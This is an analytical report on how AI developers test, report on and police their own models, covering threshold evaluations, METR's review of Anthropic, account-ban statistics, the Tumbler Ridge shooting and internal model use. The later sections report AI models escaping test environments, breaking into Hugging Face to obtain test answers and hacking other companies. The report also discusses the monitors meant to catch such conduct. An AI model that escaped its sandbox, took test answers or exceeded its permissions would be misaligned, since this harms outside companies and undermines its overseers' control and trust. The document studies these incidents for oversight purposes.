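Suppose the developer allows four attempts and the model completes 19 of the 40 tasks. That is below the limit of 20, but with so few tasks the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 33% to 62%. A cautious company would build the safeguards or run more tests, while a company in a hurry would point out that the score was below the limit.

Even when a test result is clear, the rule for responding to it may not be. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classified the model as "High" in cybersecurity ability, the first to reach that level. OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards for such a model against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard, but argued that the wording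 was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It said it had no robust way to test for that ability.

Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. Even if OpenAI's reading was right, the rule had a serious flaw, because a safeguard that depends on an ability nobody can measure may never come into force.

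Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a survey of its own staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

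### Signing off

Someone then has to weigh the test results against the cost of delaying release. The company bears that cost and can easily calculate it, while the harm from a dangerous model is uncertain and falls largely on people outside the company.

Anthropic's current policy requires big advances in capability to be approved by several parties, including the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counts these vetoes among the most important parts of the policy, although he regards the whole as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". A veto helps only if its holder has enough information to use it, and that information comes mostly from the staff who ran the tests.

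Developers sometimes decide not to release a model. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal system called "Model 2", which was apparently more powerful than its best product and which it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A company may also have commercial reasons for not selling a model, such as high running costs, and it can still use the model itself.

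### Writing the public report

After the decision, the developer chooses what to tell everyone else. In the example, it could truthfully write that the model fell below the threshold, or that one more attempt per task would probably have put the model over. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a developer has softened or withheld negative findings.

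Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an unusual case in which an outsider could compare the public wording with the private one. The company's policy sets a threshold for research that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that it has two parts:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
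2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to more computing power or other inputs.

In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

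METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, so it was not false. But by leaving out the company's doubt, it made Anthropic look more safely below its own threshold than the company believed it was.

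### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The review came out of a much larger investigation. Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR is funded by donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29, who held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

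METR's access was limited in that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question.

METR released its findings on November 5 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that someone can check. The team was not unanimous, and its estimates varied a good deal with the method:

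| Basis | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Anthropic's benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR suggested that the figure in the last row might be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the later increase look bigger than it was.

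METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In informal polls in October, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it conflicts less with a doubling of overall progress than it seems to. Cotra, who works at METR but was not on this project, reasons that progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so the algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If finding better algorithms depends equally on researchers'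 labour and on computing power for experiments, and only the labour speeds up, it would have to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

Cotra concludes that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. METR's figures aren't quite enough to confirm this, because the policy calls for comparing current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and METR compared it with one particular 19-month period.

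Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR said the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still share its main conclusions and say where they relied on redacted evidence. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

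Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that many of its conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's explanation is believable, since rivals would value a description of how a leading developer speeds up its research. But Anthropic would naturally give the same explanation if the evidence were embarrassing, and only METR and Anthropic can tell which reason applies.

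Public data would have been a poor substitute. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump. The acceleration becomes hard to deny only when the unreleased models are included.

### Bad news that developers have published

Developers fairly often publish findings that count against them, which they would rarely do if self-interest controlled the whole process. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed an eleven-month gap, unnoticed at the time, in the automatic filters meant to catch dangerous requests. Because of the gap, Anthropic retroactively worsened its rating for known chemical and biological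 weapons, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that the company had disclosed alarming things it did not have to, though he was assuming that it had not left out the worst. OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" before anyone forced it to.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had hacked three other companies some months before, after a contractor put a test environment online by mistake. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) give both companies credit but argue that the public knows about the incidents only because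 the companies chose to tell. This is truer of Anthropic than of OpenAI, because Hugging Face's security team had also noticed the intrusion and could have reported it. Freedman runs an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI developers.

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatically accelerated research. In an amended filing on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

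This counts against the view that a developer will always find itself just below its own limits. But METR had published its assessment five days earlier, so a denial would have been awkward. A company that misleads investors in such a filing also risks lawsuits, so it has a reason to be candid that it may not have in an ordinary safety report. And the admission had less serious consequences than it once would have, because Anthropic had already withdrawn its promise to pause. If Karnofsky was right about the old policy, the withdrawal may have made the company more willing to report that it had crossed a line. Attaching severe consequences to a threshold gives a developer more reason to act safely, but also makes it more reluctant to find that it has reached the threshold.

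### Bias or honest error?

A developer that underestimates a danger may be protecting its sales, or it may be making a mistake that anyone would make with such new methods. For example, people without Anthropic's commercial interests also erred in their 2026 estimates of research speed. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Anthropic's August figure of just under two was closer to METR's later estimate than either of these expectations.

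Outsiders have also suspected Anthropic of exaggerating what its models can do. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research doubted the company's suggestion that its Mythos model had quadrupled its employees' productivity. Such an exaggeration could also be self-interested, since a company that sells AI to businesses benefits when customers believe it makes workers faster. The direction of an error is therefore evidence of bias only when it is clear which answer the company would have preferred.

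METR's reviews do not show a consistent pattern either. In March, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from its Opus 4.6 model was "generally clearly represented". It was much more critical of the sections on automated research in February and August, where the overlooked danger and the public wording both made the risk look smaller. But reviewers of a safety report search mainly for understated risks, so they tend to find errors of that kind.

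A better comparison would give an outside team the same model, tools and computing power as the developer's own testers. The outsiders would write down their tests, number of attempts and pass mark before seeing the developer's results. Each team would record its verdict separately, and both would repeat the process over many releases. If the disagreements are honest, the developer should sometimes be stricter than the outsiders and sometimes more lenient. If the developer were more lenient in seven of ten disagreements, that would be weak evidence of bias, because a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time. Ten out of ten would happen by chance only about one time in a thousand.

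The comparison should also include tests on which no release depends. A developer that was more lenient than outsiders on all the tests might have weaker methods. If it was more lenient only when a release depended on the result, self-interest would be the likelier cause. If both the developer and the outsiders missed an ability that users later discovered, the cause would be inadequate testing science, and using independent testers instead would not have helped.

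METR's work at Anthropic covered only one company, and METR did not test the unreleased models itself, so it was not a comparison of this kind. An earlier pilot covered four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the risks from AI agents working inside them, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Repeating that pilot with tests the developers had also run, and publishing both sets of verdicts, would begin to supply the missing evidence.

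## How hard do AI developers enforce their rules against misuse?

Nobody outside the companies can tell how hard AI developers enforce their rules, because developers publish how many users they punish but not how many break the rules. Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months. The increase could come from much more misuse, much better detection, or some of each. Individual cases show more about how enforcement works, though they mostly show times when it failed.

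### From a flagged conversation to a closed account

OpenAI's usage policies forbid threats, terrorism, weapons development and illicit activity, among other things. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) describe how the company enforces them:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and upload. Some are classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a text or image is to break a rule. Others compare files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images, a method called hash-matching.
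2. Trained staff read the flagged conversation in context. They can dismiss it, pass it on for closer review, or decide that the user broke a rule.
3. OpenAI warns the user, limits the account or closes it. After a serious violation it also tries to close the user's other accounts.
4. The user can appeal to OpenAI.
5. In a small number of cases, investigators assess the danger to other people. If they consider it imminent and credible, OpenAI tells the police.

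Human review is necessary because even an accurate classifier flags many innocent people when offenders are rare. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and 10,000 of them are planning a crime with it. If a classifier flags 90% of those 10,000 and 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 9,000 offenders and about 100,000 innocent users. Only about one in twelve flagged users is then an offender, and reviewers have to identify which ones.

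The developer decides how many reviewers to pay and how sensitive to make the classifier. A less sensitive setting produces fewer false alarms and costs less, but misses more criminals. The NYSE made a similar choice with its surveillance software, whose settings missed most of the specialists' improper trades. It is unclear how much flagged material OpenAI's staff read. In April 2026 the company wrote that trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations, but in May it wrote only that its team "may review" flagged content.

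OpenAI's appeals process is weaker than that of the New York Stock Exchange, whose decisions a firm can eventually appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI hears appeals against its own decisions, and it says that it "may" tell users the reasons for a penalty and "may reassess" the case.

### What the published figures count

Anthropic publishes its bans every six months on a page called the Transparency Hub. The figures below come from Anthropic's edition of February 2025 and its editions of August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026:

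| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic gives no reason for the jump in 2026. The rows may also cover slightly different kinds of bans. In the first two editions, Anthropic described bans for breaking its usage policy. Since January 2026 it has also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its policy on which countries it serves, so some bans may have nothing to do with dangerous use. That change can't explain the latest jump, because the previous edition used the same description.

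OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives no total of closed accounts, but it does give the number of reports the company sent to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for suspected child sexual exploitation. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 a year earlier. The 2025 figure was 80 times that of a similar period in 2024, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025). OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image, so these figures don't show the number of offenders.

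Anthropic sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, including 2,018 from a classifier that looks for previously uncatalogued images. Its August 2025 edition mentioned only hash-matching, which finds images that are already known. At least part of the increase in reports therefore came from better detection. A developer without such a classifier would have filed fewer reports and appeared to have less misuse.

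OpenAI also publishes case studies of misuse. Between February 2024 and October 2025, it disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of accounts, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The studies are useful for learning how scammers and governments use AI, but OpenAI chooses which cases to publish.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not give a figure for any earlier quarter, name the countries involved, or say how many referrals led to arrests.

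In the European Union, developers have less choice about what to publish. The Digital Services Act requires OpenAI to issue regular reports on how it moderates content, but the reports cover only its activity in the EU. Anthropic also publishes such reports for certain features of its Claude chatbot.

### Why more bans may mean more misuse

Leaving mistakes aside, the number of bans depends on three things:

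bans = violators × share detected × share of those detected who are banned

Only the developer knows the last of these, and perhaps nobody knows the other two. Suppose that a developer bans 10,000 accounts in one half-year and 20,000 in the next. Any of the following invented explanations would fit:

| | Violators | Share detected | Share of those banned | Bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half-year | 100,000 | 20% | 50% | 10,000 |
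| Second half-year, if misuse doubled | 200,000 | 20% | 50% | 20,000 |
| If detection improved | 100,000 | 40% | 50% | 20,000 |
| If punishment became harsher | 100,000 | 20% | 100% | 20,000 |
| If misuse quadrupled and detection got worse | 400,000 | 10% | 50% | 20,000 |

In the last row, bans double although the developer has become worse at finding violators. A total can also hide a complete failure in one area. For example, Anthropic's ban totals did not reveal the eleven-month gap in its filters for dangerous requests.

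An auditor could measure detection directly by opening 100 accounts, using them to break the rules in ways agreed with the developer's senior managers, and counting how many the enforcement staff caught and how soon. The share caught would estimate the detection rate for those kinds of violation. The auditor could instead read a random sample of real conversations and check how many of the violations in it the developer had found. This would cover kinds of misuse that the auditor had not thought of, but it would require reading many innocent people's private conversations, and the sample would have to be enormous to measure detection of rare crimes.

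Developers could also publish figures for the earlier stages of enforcement. The NYSE's failure became obvious when the SEC set out how few of the exchange's alerts had led to a penalty. An AI developer could similarly report the number of flagged accounts, human reviews, warnings, bans and police referrals for each type of violation. It should report free users, subscribers and large business customers separately, because leniency towards valuable customers would show up as different penalties for the same offence. Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals don't separate these groups.

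OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. The company says the reports will cover how it detects and responds to violence and how well its safeguards work. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country. If the first report gives only another total, it will do little to help readers judge how hard the company enforces its rules.

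### The account linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, injured about 25 and then killed herself in Tumbler Ridge, a remote Canadian town, according to police cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

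OpenAI's vice-president for global policy described the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to refer her to the police. They found a violation but not the "credible and imminent planning" of violence that OpenAI required for a referral. Detection, review and punishment therefore all worked as OpenAI had designed them, and the company kept the information to itself because the case did not meet its standard for calling the police.

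O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since changed that standard. Reviewers can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and they would have referred this account under the new criteria. OpenAI began revising its criteria some months before the letter, with help from mental health and police experts.

British Columbia gives a more damaging account in a lawsuit filed in California in September 2026, alleging that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested this claim, and O'Leary's letter mentions no such disagreement. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, reports that OpenAI responded to the suit with condolences and a promise to keep working with governments and police. The company has refused the province's request for the chat records,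 which could help settle the question.

Victims and their families have also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the new suits resulted from OpenAI abandoning mediation, The Canadian Press reported in *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI has asked a California court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. The plaintiffs also face a legal obstacle because no court has yet held that an AI company has a duty to warn the police, as Sharma (2026) explains in *B.C. sues OpenAI*.

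If the province's allegation is true, OpenAI's reviewers, like the NYSE's internal auditors, recognised a problem but could not make anyone act on it. Other OpenAI employees may have been in the same position. Unnamed sources cited in AI Law Wiki's *News-OpenAI-Violence-Reporting-Failures-May-2026* (2026) said that employees complained internally in May 2026 that the company was failing to alert the police to users' violent plans.

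It would not follow that the leaders were protecting revenue. The company had already given up this customer by banning her, so a phone call to the police would have cost it almost nothing more. But users may confide less in a chatbot whose maker often reports them, and many innocent people write about violence, so commercial interest and respect for privacy both favour a high standard for referrals. The standard alone therefore doesn't show OpenAI's motive. Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. If one of a thousand users with equally alarming accounts later attacks somebody, a policy that would have stopped the attack would also have sent the police to the other 999.

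### Accounts that are easy to replace

The ban did not keep Van Rootselaar off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but it discovered her second account only after her name became public. CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic, says she kept using the service through various accounts.

In Reiffen and Robe's model, deterrence depends on the size of the penalty as well as the chance of being caught. An exchange can fine or suspend a broker, but the heaviest penalty an AI developer can impose itself is usually closing the account. Suppose a fraudster expects to make $500 with a chatbot's help and a new account costs him $20. Even if the developer closes his account after every fraud, he gains $480 each time. If a new account is free, he loses nothing when the old one is closed. Closing accounts then interrupts misuse without deterring it, so the developer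 has to catch violators before they do harm. Because accounts are easy to replace, 11.4 million banned accounts may also belong to far fewer people.

Checking users' identities makes a ban harder to evade. From July 2026, Anthropic planned to ask holders of personal accounts for photo identification and a selfie when it suspected abuse or underage use, according to the blog post *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026). The requirement did not apply to corporate customers or to programmers who connect their own software to the model. The exemption could be favouritism towards customers who pay more, but a company with a signed contract is also easier to identify than a person who has given only an email address.

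Losing a free user's account matters little to the user or the developer. A business that has built its products on one developer's model has much more to lose from a ban, so it may behave well, as Min and Jin's listed companies did. But the developer would also lose a large customer, which gives it a financial reason not to impose the ban.

### Wrongful bans and intrusive monitoring

Other critics complain that developers punish users too readily. No AI Lockout, a campaign against wrongful account closures, argues that users need a real review of their appeal and an explanation, and that many get only "a form and silence". It cites Anthropic's figures for late 2025, when about 3% of appeals succeeded.

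A low success rate of appeals could mean that the bans were sound or that the reviewers rarely admitted mistakes. The rate may have risen to 11% in early 2026 because Anthropic banned more people wrongly or because it reviewed appeals more carefully. It reversed 42,000 bans in six months, so the number of wrongful bans is not small.

The total number of wrongful bans is unknown because the number of users who appealed was only about 3.5% of the number Anthropic banned. If the remaining bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million of the 11.4 million were mistakes. That is probably far too high, because someone who did nothing wrong has more reason to appeal than a scammer with several other accounts. But 42,000 may be too low, since some innocent users will have given up or gone to a competitor. Anthropic could narrow the range by re-examining a random sample of unappealed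 bans.

Enforcement also requires developers to read conversations that users may consider private, which can have serious consequences. To support its claim that referrals help to stop violent plots, OpenAI linked to a report about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Police accused him of having conversations with ChatGPT, spread across two months, about killing his son, who was eight, and attacking officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities, according to the report, which Rijo summarises. The man spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

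The referral may have saved a child's life, or it may have put an innocent man in jail for nearly two months. In either case, the ChatGPT replies that the lawyer says are missing could show whether the man was serious and whether ChatGPT encouraged him. A developer that hands over only the user's messages could be protecting itself from scrutiny of its product's role, though there is no evidence that OpenAI withheld the replies for that reason.

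Governments also ask for data. OpenAI received 309 requests in the second half of 2025, disclosing data in 209 cases, and 794 requests in the first half of 2026. These numbers are tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but they exclude referrals that OpenAI makes on its own initiative. Anthropic now needs only a "good faith belief", rather than a formal subpoena, to give police personal information and conversations from personal accounts, according to the same blog post that described its identity checks.

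### Did developers protect customers better than outsiders?

A company that cares only about profit has more reason to prevent harm to its customers than harm to strangers. The public record doesn't clearly show that AI developers enforce their rules more strictly to protect customers, partly because the two kinds of harm are so different.

In several lawsuits, families allege that ChatGPT conversations contributed to or encouraged harm to the children who were using it, which OpenAI disputes. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers that reminds them to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours and lets parents set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, as NBC Palm Springs reported in *OpenAI Launches 'ChatGPT for Teens' With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). Many teenagers use ChatGPT for free, so they are customers only in a loose sense, although their parents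 may pay for it and can complain.

The victims at Tumbler Ridge were outsiders. OpenAI does not seem to have acted later to protect outsiders than to protect users. It introduced parental controls in the autumn of 2025 and began revising its criteria for police referrals at about the same time. But it left more to its own judgement when protecting outsiders. Parents who link their accounts to a teenager's can change many settings themselves, while a potential victim of violence knows nothing about the conversation and depends entirely on OpenAI's decision to call the police.

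The sexualised images that people made with xAI's chatbot Grok in early 2026 are a clearer example of harm to outsiders. Someone who appears in such an image may never have used Grok. If so, the only customer xAI could lose was the user who asked for the image. Unlike in the Tumbler Ridge case, the model itself produced the harmful material, so xAI could reduce the harm by changing what Grok would draw, without identifying or punishing any users.

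Child sexual exploitation is the main exception to the expected pattern. Its victims are often outsiders, yet developers send authorities far more reports about it than about anything else. OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in six months, compared with somewhat more than 200 referrals for possible violence in three months. American law requires companies to report apparent child exploitation, while OpenAI set its own standard for reporting threats of violence, and this difference probably explains some of the gap. But known images are also much easier to recognise than sincere threats, and may be more common.

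Courts and regulators could uncover better evidence than the companies have published. Several US states sued over AI products in 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, opened an investigation. Accusations alone are not proof, but lawyers and investigators can demand internal records. The SEC's case against the NYSE made the exchange's alert figures public. The Tumbler Ridge suits could show whether OpenAI's reviewers wanted to call the police and, if they did, who overruled them.

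## Do AI developers hold themselves to the rules they set for others?

AI developers do not always hold themselves to the rules they set for others. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tested models internally without safeguards that they put on the versions they sell, and in both cases the models broke into other companies' computers. Developers also decide which competitors may buy access to their models, and they have cut some off. These two practices are the closest things in AI to an exchange favouring its own trading affiliate, though neither matches it exactly.

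### Working with a model before customers can

AI developers usually use a new model internally before anyone outside the company can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners because it feared that wider access would speed up attacks on operating systems and browsers.

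Developers spend part of this time on safety testing, which protects the public, but they also use the model for their own work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic has said its staff used Mythos Preview widely in the later stages of its development. Redwood Research doubted that the model quadrupled their productivity, but even a 20% gain would matter to a company racing its rivals. Some of Anthropic's customers make coding tools that compete with its own, and their engineers had only the older models. Using a model for work while competitors cannot is the part of internal use that most resembles the data link that Pipeline gave its affiliate and refused to an outside dealer.

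Staff may also have versions of a model that customers cannot get. A "helpful-only" version lacks the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Developers have good reason to make one, because they can't learn much about whether a model could help somebody produce a virus if it refuses to answer. But a helpful-only version would be a powerful tool for a dishonest employee. Delaney and colleagues add that internal models often have access to the company's code, training systems and security controls, so a model that misbehaves there can do damage that a customer's version could not.

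### How internal rules differ from public ones

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) compares what nine developers have published, or told the institute, about controlling models that they use themselves:

| Developer | Controls on internal use |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promises, at a threshold for automated research, to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems |
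| OpenAI | Has an AI monitor that reviews its standard internal coding agents and alerts staff |
| Google DeepMind | Promises extra safeguards for certain models if it judges the risk from internal use unacceptable |
| Meta | Promises regular assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Z.ai | Has formal rules, less strict than those for release, and monitors use |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No public plan found |

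Z.ai, a Chinese company, was unusually direct in admitting that it holds itself to a lower standard. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work on its model only after many OpenAI teams had begun using it. It had given the same answer in late 2025, in the institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025). OpenAI may well have run its own tests earlier. But in both surveys another developer said that outside testing came before internal use, so the order seems to be a choice.

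OpenAI has become more concerned about internal use of its models. In late 2025 it wrote that models with "Critical" abilities, a level none of its models had reached, would need extra safeguards during development. By mid-2026 it accepted that internal use becomes a concern at the lower "High" level in cybersecurity. The clause that OpenAI read narrowly when it released GPT-5.3-Codex covers large-scale internal use of a model with High cybersecurity ability.

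Developers have published much less about who may approve an exception. In the 2025 survey, two of the five developers said that employees who want a helpful-only model must apply with a legitimate research need and get access for a limited time. Charnock and colleagues want every developer to disclose which internal uses it forbids, roughly how many employees have access, how senior they are, and what rules they must follow. Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that the whole industry enforce usage rules against companies' own employees, including chief executives. Anthropic has made no public commitment about its own executives comparable to its rules for customers, who can lose their accounts for violations.

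California's and New York's laws require large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan.

### What happened with the safeguards off

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI had run the evaluation with weaker safeguards than those in the versions its customers use.

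OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. METR and Redwood Research separately investigated why the models had behaved as they did and published their report on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's.

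OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives two estimates of how much the missing safeguards mattered. OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, and found that they could reduce the model's tendency to attack computer infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also estimated that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight during the investigation, so the second estimate may be too favorable. Still, both estimates suggest that OpenAI already had much of what it needed to prevent the break-in but had not applied it to its own test.

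OpenAI weakened the safeguards to learn what the models could do. Switching off refusals makes sense for that purpose, because a model that declines to attack anything will score zero however skilled it is. But it's a poor reason to leave out monitoring, which alerts staff to attacks on the wrong target without limiting the model's performance. OpenAI already knew how to do this, since it was monitoring most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.

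Weak internal procedures contributed too. One OpenAI team noticed in late May that a model was reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not see the significance of this. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Staff who receive the most serious kind of alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

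OpenAI also paused some of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold, which it said caused significant costs and delays. A company that cared only about speed probably would not have done that. However, Gioino (2026) reported in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI disclosed another escape in September and paused training again.

Anthropic's case was similar. When its models hacked three companies during testing, they were running without the monitoring and classifiers that it uses on public versions. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in late September that the models AI developers use internally often have not gone through much safety testing. He thought that running them with "cyber safeguards off" might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but he did not say which. He also doubted that the evaluations published before a release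 reflect how developers have used the model. That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on those evaluations, because the version that staff use can be dangerous even if the public version is safe.

### Too dangerous to sell, but not to use?

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that many employees no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills heard this in November 2026 from more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some people at the companies wanted to keep future models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Researchers and employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profits ahead of safety. The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to tell how many employees hold these views.

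OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to allow more security work.

In its reply, Anthropic identifies the weakness of an internal-only policy. Such a policy reduces misuse by criminals, who can no longer open an account, but it does not stop a model from attacking other companies from inside the developer's own systems, as OpenAI's did in July. It would also leave the developer as the only company that could work with the model. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become more reluctant to sell models that speed up AI research, because selling them would help competitors.

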